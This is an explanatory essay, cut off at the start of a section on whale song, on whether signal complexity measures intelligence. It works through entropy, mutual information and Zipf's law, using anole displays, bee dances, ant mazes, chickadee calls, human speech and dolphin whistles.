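# Signal complexity as a measure of intelligence, in animals and in AI

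## What is signal complexity, and why is it taken as a sign of intelligence?

Signal complexity is a measure of how elaborate a communication system is. It can refer to how many distinct elements the system has, how unpredictably its users draw on them, or how the elements fit together. Biologists have measured it in birdsong, lizard displays and bee dances. People who judge AI systems do something similar, usually without numbers, when they read a polished answer and conclude that an able system wrote it. Both groups are interested in the ability behind the signal. Intelligence has many definitions, but a workable one is capability: what an animal or an AI system can do across tasks, including new ones. Because capability is harder to measure than signals are to record, complexity often serves as a proxy for it.

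Some small lizards in Puerto Rico show the trouble with treating signal complexity as a sign of intelligence. Male anoles defend their territories by bobbing their heads and extending the dewlap, a coloured flap of skin at the throat. In *Why does the complexity of functionally equivalent signals vary across closely related species?*, Nelson, Sherwin and Ord (2022) estimate that these displays contain between 6.54 and 15.40 bits each. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice where both answers are equally likely. For comparison, they cite 7.43 bits for the honeybee's waggle dance, which directs nestmates to food, and 4.64 and 5.79 bits for the vocalisations of two species of chickadee, a small North American songbird. The anole displays therefore range from slightly less information than the bee's dance to about twice as much.

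According to Anole Annals' *Do Anoles Display with Greater Complexity than English?* (2022), a blog post from the research team, the paper's referees accepted the lizard numbers but not the idea that a mere lizard's signals might be more complex than a songbird's. The post acknowledges that some of their objections were reasonable, because the team had measured its lizards more thoroughly than earlier researchers had measured other animals. Still, the ranking is shocking only to someone who expects more intelligent animals to produce more complex signals.

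### Counts, entropy and information

A signal is a sound, movement, mark or text that one party produces and that affects what another party does. Biologists usually add a condition about its origins. In *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* (Beecher, 2021), the condition is that natural selection shaped or maintained the signal because it conveys information. A blow and a growl may both make an opponent back down, but only the growl is a signal under this definition, because it evolved to convey information.

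The most common measure of complexity is repertoire size, the number of distinct signals that an individual or a species produces. In *Social complexity as a proximate and ultimate factor in communicative complexity*, a review of work on animal societies and their signals, Freeberg, Dunbar and Ord (2012) point out a weakness in such counts. Many calls blend into one another, and the animals may not attend to, or even be able to hear, a difference that a researcher can find statistically in a recording.

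Entropy depends on how evenly an animal uses its signals as well as on how many it has. Claude Shannon introduced the measure in 1948 as part of information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. If each signal occurs with some probability p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over all the signals. The result is the average unpredictability of a signal, in bits. Two equally common calls give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and eight give 3. An animal that has four calls but gives one of them 97 times in a hundred, and each of the others once, has an entropy of only about 0.24 bits. Its repertoire size is still four.

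None of this has anything to do with what the calls are about. Shannon was writing for engineers, who have to carry every message whether or not it means anything. The link between a signal and the world needs another quantity, mutual information, which is the number of bits that a signal removes from a receiver's uncertainty about something else. For calls and predators it is

I = H(predator) − H(predator, once the call is known)

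Suppose that hawks and snakes turn up equally often, so a listener who has heard no call has 1 bit of uncertainty about which is near. Animal A has four calls and picks among them at random, so its entropy is 2 bits. Hearing one of these calls leaves the listener as unsure as before, so the calls carry 0 bits of information about predators. Animal B has one call for hawks and another for snakes. Its entropy is only 1 bit, but a single call tells the listener which predator is near, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A is the more complex signaller by both number of calls and entropy, even though listeners learn nothing about predators from its calls.

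One animal's calls can also keep the same entropy while carrying less information about predators. If B gives the wrong call one time in ten, both calls remain equally common, so the entropy stays at 1 bit, but the information about predators drops to 0.53 bits. If B is wrong half the time, the calls carry no information about predators, and the entropy is still 1 bit. A researcher who had only recordings of the calls could not tell how often B was wrong.

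Vervet monkeys are a real case on B's side. Beecher describes their separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. When they hear the eagle call, they take cover in dense bushes; for leopards, they climb out to the tips of branches; and for snakes, they gather round the snake and harass it. With a repertoire of only three calls, each call would carry about 1.6 bits if the three dangers were equally common and the monkeys never erred, but that information matters a great deal to a vervet.

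A signal can never carry more information about the world than its own entropy. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat their lizard figures as an upper limit, which they call "information potential", until experiments test whether anoles perceive and act on all the details included in the calculation.

### Noise and structure

For a fixed set of signals, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely and none helps to predict the next, as in random noise. A machine that types 26 letters and a space at random produces about 4.75 bits of entropy per character. English text has less because spelling and grammar make many letters predictable. Weaver writes in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction to* Shannon's theory that a highly organised situation has low entropy. A search for intelligence that looked only for high entropy would therefore rank random noise above language.

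An early attempt by mathematicians at a better measure was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given sequence. The digits of pi pass statistical tests for randomness, but a short program can generate them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. If a sequence is truly random, however, no program shorter than the sequence itself can print it, so noise still scores highest.

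Charles Bennett proposed a measure based on running time, called logical depth. A sequence is deep if a computer needs a long time to produce it from a nearly shortest description. A random sequence is shallow because the program just prints a stored copy, and a million repetitions of the letter A are shallow too. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, describes depth as internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history. More precisely, an object is deep at a significance level of a given number of bits if every program that could produce it quickly is at least that many bits longer than it needs to be. Those extra bits are like ad hoc assumptions in a scientific explanation. Copying a deep object hardly changes its depth, so a bird's song repeated a hundred times would be hardly deeper than the song sung once.

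The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed another measure, effective complexity, which is the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, leaving out whatever is accidental. For a string of coin tosses, the regular part is something like "any sequence of this length", which takes very few words. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) formalized the idea in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* and proved that random strings score low.

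These measures come much closer to what people mean by a complex signal, but field biologists hardly use them, partly for mathematical reasons. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a sequence, and Bennett acknowledges that proving an object deep takes enormous effort and proving one shallow is impossible. Effective complexity also depends on what the observer counts as a regularity, a difficulty that *Measuring complexity* (2019), a review of the subject, traces to Gell-Mann and Lloyd themselves. If a bird repeats a phrase with a slight change of pitch, the formula can't be used to decide whether the change is part of the song or a slip. *Complexity Measures* (1999, updated 2025), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, describes the typical new proposal as a quantity that "can't be computed for anything you'd actually care to know about", but makes an exception for statistical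 complexity, which researchers have calculated for real data.

Animal records are also short, often only a few tens of symbols. File-compression programs, the usual stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, can make a sequence that short longer. To avoid this problem, Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015), in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, ran an enormous number of very small computer programs, counted how often each short sequence came out, and treated the frequent ones as simple. They used the running times to estimate logical depth. They then applied both estimates to published data on ants, fruit flies and rats, and recovered the findings of the original studies where entropy and compression did not. These results are encouraging, but agreement with three earlier studies is a fairly weak test. For short sequences, the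 score can also depend heavily on which programs are run, though the team reports that its scores held steady across several choices.

A newer proposal makes the observer part of the definition. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) divide the content of data into a part that an observer with limited computing power can learn and a part that remains unpredictable to it. They call the learnable part epiplexity and estimate it from the way a neural network's errors fall during training. Photographs of animals have a good deal of epiplexity, but shuffling their pixels leaves high entropy and almost nothing to learn. A sequence may therefore be structured for one observer and noise for another, which complicates any attempt to give a species a single complexity score. The structure that matters in a chickadee's call is presumably what another chickadee can pick up.

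### From signal to mind

The idea that communication reveals a mind is much older than any of these formulas. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes argued that one could build a machine that uttered words, even one that cried out when touched, but that no machine could arrange its words to answer sensibly whatever anyone might say to it, as even the dullest human can. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot answer in this way, and Descartes concluded that they lack reason. His criterion was whether replies could fit an unlimited range of occasions, not how elaborate they were, so a larger vocabulary alone would not have led him to credit a parrot with reason.

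In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing arguments about whether a machine thinks with a conversational test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Language models have since passed some versions of this test. An old objection is that a machine could pass by using only a gigantic table with a stored reply for every possible stretch of conversation. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, accept that such a table would pass, since the number of comprehensible conversations of limited length is finite, but add that it would not fit into the observable universe. Any real system that passes must therefore do something more economical than look up answers, and they consider this, a kind of compression, to be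 the basis of the cognitive ability. Their argument seems to justify inferring intelligence from long conversations with a probing judge, where stored replies run out. It gives much weaker support for that inference when the exchange is short and on familiar topics.

Humans, the best-known users of language, are also the most intelligent animals. A lifetime among other people probably also leads us to associate rich speech with general ability. But this is weak evidence about other species, because it comes from only one. Language also differs from other signals in more than the number of bits. According to Beecher, birdsong is nuanced and complex and has the acoustic material for building new messages, but birds cannot use it to say many different things. The human case supports inferring intelligence from open-ended, meaningful speech, but inferring it from any elaborate signal requires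 separate evidence.

### What a good proxy needs

A useful proxy keeps correlating with its target when the population or the incentives change. Height is a decent guide to age among schoolchildren but not among adults. The number of lines of code may indicate how much work a programmer has done, until the employer starts paying by the line. Both correlations are real under certain conditions, and the proxies fail when someone uses them outside those conditions.

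Signal complexity is vulnerable as a measure of intelligence to changes in both population and incentives. Comparing lizards with songbirds, or a person with a language model, involves a drastic change of population. Incentives change whenever the sender gains by impressing the receiver. This is common in animal signals of threat and courtship, and Beecher observes that the more effective ones are typically louder, longer, bigger or brighter. A writer who knows that examiners like long words is in a similar position, and so is an AI system if its developers train it on the approval of readers who like a confident tone.

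One error in treating complex signals as a sign of intelligence is to credit the sender with abilities that the signal does not require. This is easy to do with the honeybee's dance, which conveys the direction and distance of food to other bees. Mann (2018), in *Attribution of Information in Animal Interaction*, argues that biologists may properly describe such a signal as carrying encoded information whatever the signaller's cognitive powers. The description is apt because sender and receiver share an interest in the message getting through. Natural selection may have produced a good code without any thinking by the animal that uses it.

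Simple signals can also lead people to underestimate an animal's intelligence. Individuals of some species have learned simple versions of human language from their trainers, although Beecher stresses that no species is known to use anything similar in the wild. Lists of the different things a species signals about usually stop at about 25, even for monkeys. Beecher doubts that this limit is due to the animals' ability to produce distinct signals, or to their perception and cognition. A monkey can tell apart far more things than such a list contains.

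## How is the information in an animal's signal measured, and what do the numbers mean?

Biologists use bits to measure different things. In the anole study, bits measure how varied the displays are. In honeybee research, they measure how far a dance narrows down the location of food, and in a series of ant experiments, how much of a route the receiving ants then followed. Shannon's mathematics applies to all three quantities, but a lizard that scores higher than a bee on one may not score higher on another.

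### Variety in anole displays

Nelson and colleagues used 475 videos of territorial males of eight lizard species. They counted two populations separately in three of the species, making 11 groups, or taxa, with six to ten males in each and five to ten displays from each male. They traced how the head rose and fell and how the dewlap opened and closed, then measured features such as the number of bobs and the pauses between them. They also found 18 combinations of movements that lizards performed together, such as a push-up with a raised tail.

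Entropy needs probabilities, and a duration in seconds is not one, so the team sorted each feature into five bins. For the length of the head-bob display, they first took each male's average. The shortest average in the whole study was 0.99 seconds and the longest 44.47, so each bin covered about 8.7 seconds. They then counted what share of a taxon's males fell into each bin. Suppose a taxon has ten males, with four in the first bin, three in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. The entropy of that feature is

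H = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits

The value would be 0 if all ten males were in one bin, and 2.32, the maximum for five bins, if there were two in each. The team calculated this value for each feature and added the results.

The totals ranged from 6.54 per display in *Anolis poncensis*, which has a tiny dewlap, to 15.40 in one population of *Anolis pulchellus*. Combinations of movements contributed up to 6.69 to a total, head-bobs up to 5.11, dewlap movements up to 3.87 and dewlap colour no more than 1.02.

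Distance to rivals explained some of the differences. Males whose rivals were typically three or four metres away had more varied head-bobs. Males with more distant rivals had plainer head-bobs but combined their movements in more varied ways. Nelson and colleagues suggest that an anole cannot see fine differences in bobbing from far away but can still see a big push-up or an arched tail.

Ancestry explained the dewlap better. The team measured this with a statistic called K, which is 0 when a trait is unrelated to the family tree and about 1 when close relatives are as similar as they would be if the trait had changed at random along the tree's branches. K was 1.09 for the complexity of dewlap movements and 1.18 for the complexity of dewlap colour.

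They also found no relationship, in the six taxa with suitable data, between display complexity and the size of the whole brain, or of two regions associated with general cognition and with combining information from the senses. Six taxa are too few to rule out such a link. A comparison within one species is perhaps more telling. *Anolis gundlachi* scored 5.11 for head-bobs at one site and 2.32 at another, and it would be odd to explain that gap by a difference in intelligence.

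### Why the anole totals are upper limits

The bins hold the males' averages, so the score depends on how much males differ from one another. The measured features would score zero if every male varied his displays wildly around the same average, but they could score high if each male repeated one fixed display of his own. The method therefore comes closer to measuring how easily an observer could tell the males apart than how much any of them can convey from one display to the next, although the phrase "per display" suggests that a single display can convey up to 15.40 bits.

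The entropy figure for dewlap colour has a different problem, because the team calculated it from the share of the skin that each colour covers. A dewlap that is half red and half yellow scores 1 bit even if every male of the species has the same pattern all his life, in which case a neighbour who has seen it before learns nothing new from its colours.

Adding up the features also inflates the total unless they are independent. *Decoding collective communications using information theory tools* explains that Shannon chose a logarithm so that the information in independent outcomes would add up. When features are correlated, the sum counts the information they share more than once. If lizards raised their tails whenever they did a push-up and at no other time, an observer who saw the push-up would learn nothing more from the tail, but the tail would still add to the total.

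This error can be large. *The Chick-a-dee Call System of the Mexican Chickadee* (Ficken, Hailman and Hailman, 1994) measured it in a bird that builds its calls from four types of note. If the four types were equally common, each note would carry 2 bits. At their real frequencies, a note carries 1.21 bits. It carries only 0.36 bits for an observer who knows the previous note, and 0.21 for one who knows the previous two. On these figures, a five-note sequence would carry 10 bits if all notes were equally common and independent, but it carries only about 2.2 bits given their real frequencies and the dependence between them.

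The anole study has too few animals for a similar correction. Ten males can have at most ten different combinations of averages, and a choice among ten is 3.3 bits. A larger sample might well have revealed more combinations, but the data cannot show that the features vary independently enough to justify totals several times as high.

Some of the movements may also have little to do with content. Anoles sometimes begin a display with a few abrupt, high-amplitude movements, especially in poor light or among windblown plants. *The Visual Ecology of Anolis Lizards*, a review, describes an experiment in which adding such movements to a robotic lizard's display made nearby anoles more likely to notice it.

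### Information about the world in the bee's dance

A foraging honeybee returns to the hive and runs in a straight line while waggling her body. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the food, and its duration indicates the distance. In *The spatial information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, Schürch and Ratnieks (2015) calculated how much the dance reduces uncertainty about the food's location.

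They began with a bee who has not yet seen the dance. The longest foraging flight in the literature is 14 kilometres, so they assumed that every distance up to 14,000 metres was equally likely. Using natural logarithms, the uncertainty is

H(before) = ln 14,000 = 9.55

The dance does not reduce this to zero, because bees dance imprecisely. From earlier experiments, the researchers knew how widely the true distance scatters around the distance that an observer reads from a dance. For an average dance, the standard deviation was about 147 metres. Assuming a bell curve of that width, the remaining uncertainty is 6.41. The information about distance is the difference:

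I = 9.55 − 6.41 = 3.14 natural units

One natural unit is about 1.44 bits, so this is 4.53 bits. The dance conveys as much information as naming one of 23 equal stretches of road, each about 600 metres long.

The same calculation for direction divides the circle into 1,024 slices. The uncertainty fell from 6.93 to 4.92 nats, a difference of 2.01 nats, or 2.90 bits. This is equivalent to narrowing the direction to a sector of about 50 degrees. Distance and direction together give 7.43 bits.

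Measuring in centimetres instead of metres would increase both the "before" and "after" figures by the same amount, so the difference between them would not change. This is an advantage over plain entropy, which for a continuous quantity such as distance grows without limit as the units shrink.

The assumed range does matter, however, because information depends on what the receiver already knows as well as on the signal. Bees near the researchers' laboratory in Sussex seem not to forage beyond 7 kilometres. With that limit, the distance part of the same dance carries 3.56 bits instead of 4.53, about one bit less, as expected from halving the number of possibilities. An experienced forager who has already followed several dances that day would learn less still, and a scientist who has trained the bees to a feeder at a known distance learns nothing about distance.

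Schürch and Ratnieks also checked whether the information about distance and the information about direction could validly be added. They laid a grid over the landscape, simulated many possible food locations for each of ten real dances, and calculated the information about both components together. The result was about 7.3 bits, so very little of the sum comes from double counting. The anole totals have had no comparable check.

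J. B. S. Haldane and Helen Spurway made the first attempt at such a calculation in 1954. Using data from Karl von Frisch, who had deciphered the dance, they arrived at 2.0 bits for direction. They did not calculate a figure for distance. Their estimate for direction is lower than that of Schürch and Ratnieks. One possible explanation Schürch and Ratnieks mention is that the two sets of data came from different subspecies of bee. They also point out that von Frisch preferred to work with good dancers, which makes the dance look more accurate than it is. That preference should have raised the older estimate, so it cannot explain the difference.

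Their calculation shows what an observer could learn by reading the dance correctly. It doesn't directly measure what the other bees learn from it, although the researchers cite evidence that nestmates' accuracy is limited too.

### What ants pass on to other ants

Measuring what receivers learn is easier without decoding the signals first, because decoding is notoriously difficult. In *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour*, Zhanna Reznikova (2023) lists only two types of natural message that researchers have deciphered: the honeybee dance and fragments of the acoustic communication of several species, such as monkeys and dolphins.

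Reznikova and the mathematician Boris Ryabko got round the problem by studying ants that forage in small teams, each led by a scout. *The Use of Ideas of Information Theory for Studying "Language" and Intelligence in Ants* (Ryabko and Reznikova, 2009) describes the experiments. The researchers built mazes in which the path forked left or right up to six times in a row, with syrup at only one of the end points. They surrounded each maze with water to prevent short cuts and placed a scout at the syrup. After the scout returned to its team, they timed how long the ants touched one another with their antennae.

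Before the team set out, the researchers removed the scout so it could not lead the way. They also replaced the maze with a clean copy without food, which left no scent to follow. A maze with six forks has 64 end points, so a lucky guess is unlikely. A team that went straight to the right end point must therefore have learned the route from the scout.

When every end point is equally likely, a route with six forks takes 6 bits to specify, one for each turn. The ants' contact time rose roughly in a straight line with the number of forks, and the slope of that line gave a rate of about one bit per minute. Scouts conveyed regular routes faster, taking about a minute and a half for six left turns in a row but three minutes or more for an irregular sequence of six.

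Here the researchers set the possibilities, so they don't need an assumption like the bee's 14 kilometres. The receivers' behaviour also shows that the information arrived. But crediting the ants with 6 bits assumes that successful teams rarely go wrong, and the method measures only the information that the task requires. A scout might pass on other things about the food that the maze does not test. Nearly all of these results come from one research group, and nobody has deciphered the ants' code.

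One bit a minute is slow, but the scout has to remember a sequence of turns and convey it to others, who must then remember it too. This seems to demand more than many signals with far higher scores do.

### Putting the species in one table

The published paper compares anoles with the sagebrush lizard, bees and chickadees, but leaves out English. Terry Ord, a co-author, gives the full comparison, including English, on the blog Anole Annals. English scores 8.12 bits per word, more than the honeybee but barely half as much as the most complex anole. Ord answers "Yes! And no" to the question of whether anole displays are more complex than written English.

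Peer reviewers criticized the comparison with English so heavily that the team had to remove it. One objected that the figure was for single words and not for whole texts, which Ord accepts as fair. Ord notes that the objection about unequal thoroughness implies that other researchers have tended to measure the easiest things. That alone could distort the ranking. Entropy can't be negative, so measuring another feature either raises the total or leaves it unchanged. An animal can therefore rank higher because someone studied it more closely. The published paper concedes that, for much the same reason, a robust comparison across species is not yet possible.

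The figures also appear to be in different units. Nelson and colleagues calculated the anole scores with natural logarithms, which give natural units, but labelled the results "bits". To bring other researchers' figures into line, they used the formula

H = H′ / logₓ(e)

where H′ is the original figure and x the base of its logarithm. For a figure in true bits, x is 2 and the formula divides by 1.44. That converts bits into natural units, which is the right way to match the lizards but makes the label wrong for the whole set.

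The chickadee figures fit this explanation. One of them comes from *Information Theoretical Approaches to Chick-a-dee Calls of Carolina Chickadees (Poecile carolinensis)* (Freeberg and Lucas, 2012), which uses base 2 and includes a curve describing how often the birds use each type of call. The entropy of that curve is about 8.5 bits, or 5.9 natural units, close to the 5.79 in the anole paper. The English figure fits too, since 8.12 natural units would be 11.7 bits, close to the 11.82 bits per word that Shannon estimated in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). The exception is the honeybee figure of 7.43, which is already in true bits and seems to have entered the comparison unconverted.

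| Signal | Published figure | Probable value in bits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagebrush lizard, per display | 4.26 | 4.26 or 6.1, depending on the original base | Variety of displays |
| Black-capped chickadee, per call | 4.64 | 6.7 | Variety of calls |
| Carolina chickadee, per call | 5.79 | 8.4 | Variety of calls |
| Honeybee, per dance | 7.43 | 7.43 | Information about the location of food |
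| Written English, per word | 8.12 | 11.7 | Variety of words |
| Puerto Rican anoles, per display | 6.54 to 15.40 | 9.4 to 22.2 | Differences between males, added up over features |

When all the scores are in the same units, the bee drops below the Carolina chickadee and even the lowest-scoring anole. The mistake does not affect how the anoles rank against each other, because it changes all their scores by the same factor.

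Even in the same units, the figures measure different quantities. The bee's figure is mutual information, which already accounts for the dancer's errors, while the others are entropies, which do not. Calculating an entropy for the bee's dance, as for the lizards' displays, would not make the figures comparable, because the result would depend on the choice of bins. With five bins for distance and five for direction, the dance could score at most about 4.6 bits. With one bin for every metre and 1,024 for direction, the maximum would be nearly 24. Nelson and colleagues found that scores in their own study were closely correlated whether they used three bins or five, with a median correlation of 0.90. This supports comparisons among anoles, but a comparison with bees requires absolute values, which still depend on the bins.

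Even for a single species, the entropy depends on what the researcher assumes. American Scientist's *The Complex Call of the Carolina Chickadee* describes a typical call as two introductory notes, roughly one harsher note and three concluding ones. Freeberg and Lucas recorded 5,591 such calls in Tennessee and distinguished six types of note. If a bird could use any of the six types at any position in a five-note call, the entropy would be 12.9 bits. But the birds follow strict rules about order, and the sample contained only 1,093 different calls. If all of those were equally common, the entropy would be 10.1 bits. Some calls are much more common than others, which lowers the entropy to about 8.5 bits, the figure used in the comparison.

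The score also depends on how researchers classify notes. Jack Hailman and the Fickens used four note types in their earlier study of black-capped chickadees, in 1985, while Freeberg and Lucas used six. Freeberg and Lucas acknowledge that the extra types account for part of the Carolina chickadee's higher score, but they also found that black-capped chickadees repeat notes more often, which makes their calls more predictable.

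Lucas and Freeberg (2007), in *"Information" and the chick-a-dee call*, wrote that even after two decades of research, little was known about how much these calls convey to other chickadees. The calls do vary with events. Ficken and colleagues found that almost three-quarters of a Mexican chickadee's calls had one structure when the bird was undisturbed on its territory with its mate, but other structures made up at least half of the calls when a model owl, an owl's hoots or a person near the nest disturbed it. But a bird is either disturbed or not, so a call can convey at most 1 bit about this, however high the entropy of the whole call system. The rest of the entropy may reflect other things, such as the caller's identity, or variation that doesn't matter to a listener.

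### Human speech at 39 bits per second, or 13

Two reasonable methods can give very different estimates of the information in human speech. Coupé, Oh, Dediu and colleagues (2019) recorded people reading aloud in 17 languages for *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They counted syllables per second and used large collections of text to estimate how unpredictable a syllable is to someone who knows the one before it. Multiplying the two gave an average of about 39 bits per second. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tend to talk faster, so the rates were fairly similar across languages.

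Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The unbearable slowness of being*, arrived at about 13 bits per second for English. They took a normal speaking rate of 160 words per minute, five letters per word and roughly 1 bit per letter:

160 × 5 × 1 / 60 ≈ 13 bits per second

The low figure for each letter comes from Shannon's 1951 paper, in which people guessed the next letter of a text after reading what came before. They were often right because they knew the language and could follow the meaning. Coupé and colleagues measured how predictable each syllable is from the previous syllable alone, so much more of the speech counts as surprising.

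Context also lowers the figure for written English, from nearly 12 bits per word when words are considered one at a time to about 5 bits for a five-letter word when the preceding text is taken into account. The figures for anole displays and chickadee calls have not been reduced for context in this way. Neither speech rate includes the speaker's tone of voice, emotion or identity, much of which a listener also picks up. An ordinary digital telephone line uses 64,000 bits per second for the same conversation because it has to transmit the sound itself.

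The human figure of 13 bits per second is almost 800 times the ants' one bit per minute, but the two were measured differently. The ants' figure comes from a test with receivers and a known set of routes, while the human figure comes from the predictability of text. A fairer comparison would give people the ants' task. Someone calling out "left" or "right" twice a second would pass on 2 bits per second, about 120 times the ants' rate but far below either estimate for speech. The rate is lower because each word only tells the listener which of two turns to take, however many other words the speaker knows.

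Bit counts are therefore most useful when researchers keep the features, bins and set of possibilities the same, as they can when comparing one anole with another or a short maze with a longer one. Comparing species requires the same sort of message, the same prior knowledge in the receivers and the same unit of signal or time. Even then, the result would compare only the animals' communication in that task.

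## Do language-like statistics show a language-like mind?

Because bit counts are so hard to compare across species, some researchers have looked instead for a pattern that animal signals might share with human language. The best-known candidate is Zipf's law, which concerns how often people use each word. In English, "the" is about twice as common as "of" and three times as common as "and". More generally, a word's frequency f depends on its rank r, where the most common word has rank 1:

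f ∝ 1 / r^α, with α close to 1

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the points fall near a straight line with a slope of −1. The law is named after the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who popularised it from the 1930s, although *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it to a 1916 work by Estoup. The fit is only approximate. According to *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*, the most common words occur less often than the law predicts.

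Almost all languages come close to Zipf's law, and his explanation could apply to animals too. He thought that speakers would find it easiest to use a few words for everything, that listeners would prefer a separate word for each thing, and that the law resulted from the compromise. An animal that used all its calls equally often would produce a flat line, and one that nearly always gave the same call would produce a very steep one. A slope near −1 therefore seemed a possible sign of a balance like that in language.

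### Dolphin whistles and signals from space

In 1995, Laurance Doyle was helping two specialists in animal behaviour, Brenda McCowan and Sean Hanser, sort the whistles of bottlenose dolphins at Marine World in Vallejo, California. *Look who's talking*, a magazine article about the work, describes how they borrowed their methods from the telecoms industry. In *Quantitative tools for comparing animal communication systems*, McCowan, Hanser and Doyle (1999) then applied Zipf's law and entropy to the whistles.

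*Complexity in Animal Communication* (Smith, 2013) reports a slope of nearly −1, as in human language. Its entropy figures come from 493 whistles of 27 types, excluding another 75 types that the team had heard only once. A whistle carried 1.92 bits on average, falling to 1.15 for an observer who knew the previous whistle and 0.56 for one who knew the previous two. The order of the whistles therefore seemed to matter. But 27 types allow 19,683 different sequences of three, and the sample contained only 346 sequences of that length. A sample this small makes whistles look more predictable than they are. Smith's largest correction for this raises the 0.56 to 0.73.

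The entropy also gives some reason to doubt the slope. If 27 types of whistle followed Zipf's law exactly, their entropy would be about 4 bits, twice the dolphins' 1.92. The dolphins must have used a few whistles much more often than the law predicts. A line fitted on logarithmic scales can hide this, because it may give the same weight to a whistle heard two times as to one heard two hundred times. *Shannon entropy as a robust estimator of Zipf's Law* warns that different ways of estimating the slope can mislead in real data, and recommends using entropy instead.

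Neither measure requires a translation, so both could be useful in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). *Information Theory Applied to Animal Communication Systems* proposes that researchers plot the frequencies of a signal's elements to get a first estimate of its complexity, then calculate entropies to look for deeper structure.

Natural processes can produce Zipf's law without anyone sending a message. Scientific American's *Birdsong follows a fundamental law of human language* (2026) mentions earthquake magnitudes and solar flare intensities as examples. A telescope pointed at an active star might therefore detect a "language-like" distribution of flares. A search for Zipf's law could also miss a real message, because efficient compression removes predictable patterns. A well-compressed transmission would look much like noise to a receiver who did not know the code.

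### A keyboard and a die

The main objection to reading much into Zipf's law, which the psychologist George Miller raised in 1957, before the dolphin study, is that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random would produce nearly the same pattern.

Suppose the keyboard has 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, and a "word" is any string of letters between spaces. Each additional letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, because the monkey has to hit one particular key out of 27. It also multiplies the number of possible words by 26. If we ignore empty words, where the monkey hits the space bar twice in a row, the frequencies are as follows.

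| Length of word | Number of possible words | Ranks | Frequency of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | 26 | 1 to 26 | 1 in 702 |
| 2 letters | 676 | 27 to 702 | 1 in 18,954 |
| 3 letters | 17,576 | 703 to 18,278 | 1 in 511,758 |

From one row to the next, the ranks grow by a factor of about 26 and the frequencies shrink by a factor of 27. To get the exponent, let L be the number of letters in a word. Its rank is roughly proportional to 26^L, so L grows as log r / log 26. Its frequency is proportional to 27^(−L). Putting these together gives

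f ∝ 27^(−log r / log 26) = r^(−log 27 / log 26) ≈ 1 / r^1.01

The exponent is almost exactly 1, as in Zipf's law, although the monkey has no vocabulary and is not communicating anything. Zipf also observed that common words tend to be short, a pattern linguists call the law of abbreviation or brevity. *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (2025) shows that random typing also satisfies a form of this law, as the table suggests.

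Suzuki, Buck and Tyack (2005), in *The use of Zipf's law in animal communication analysis*, applied the objection to dolphins, using a die instead of a keyboard. A six is the space and the other five faces are letters, so the sequence 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 contains the "words" 152 and 32435. The same derivation gives an exponent of log 6 / log 5, or about 1.11. If a die can produce something close to Zipf's law, finding the law in whistles does not show that dolphins are communicating, let alone that they have anything like language.

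McCowan and her colleagues defended their approach the same year in *The appropriate use of Zipf's law in animal communication studies*. Their case is strongest if the law is only a preliminary test, as in the SETI proposal, and entropy is then used to examine the order of the signals. But a preliminary test is useful only if it screens something out, and sequences generated by rolling dice pass this one.

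### What a random typist gets wrong

Real language differs from random typing in detail. In the table, the 26 most common words are equally frequent, whereas the most common word in English is about twice as frequent as the next. Giving the letters unequal probabilities makes the frequencies fall more smoothly, but other differences remain. *Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences* cites Howes's 1968 objection that Miller's model ranks words strictly by length. English words don't follow this order, since "the" is more common than "a", and "people" is more common than "ox".

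In *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010) used three statistical tests to compare real texts with randomly typed ones. The two kinds of text did not match, even when the researchers set the parameters of the random typing to suit the particular real text.

A random typist also produces each word independently of the ones before it, so no word helps to predict the next. Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan (2012), in *The span of correlations in dolphin whistle sequences*, tested whether dolphins could be producing whistles in the same way. Using the 1999 recordings, which included sequences from 17 dolphins, they calculated how much information each whistle gave about those that followed it. They compared the results with ten million random reorderings for each dolphin.

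Neighbouring whistles were significantly related in 11 of the 16 dolphins with usable data under one method of reordering, and in 7 under another. Chance alone would produce about one such dolphin. Overall, the relationship extended four whistles back by the first method but only two by the second. Most sequences were short, averaging around three whistles, so the evidence for the longer links comes from only a few animals.

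Dolphin whistles are not random, but the evidence for this comes from their order, which Zipf's law ignores, so the critics were right that the law by itself shows very little. Order doesn't imply language either. Weather has order too, since rain one day makes rain the next day more likely. Ferrer-i-Cancho, Lusseau and McCowan (2016), in *Parallels of human language in the behavior of bottlenose dolphins*, defend the comparison between dolphins and people but accept that the similarities need not come from language, communication or sophisticated cognition.

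### Cutting up song as infants cut up speech

All these counts depend on what the researcher treats as a "word". Dolphin whistles have silences between them, but in humpback whale song it is unclear where one unit ends and the next begins. Individual sounds form phrases, repeated phrases form themes, and a series of themes forms a song.

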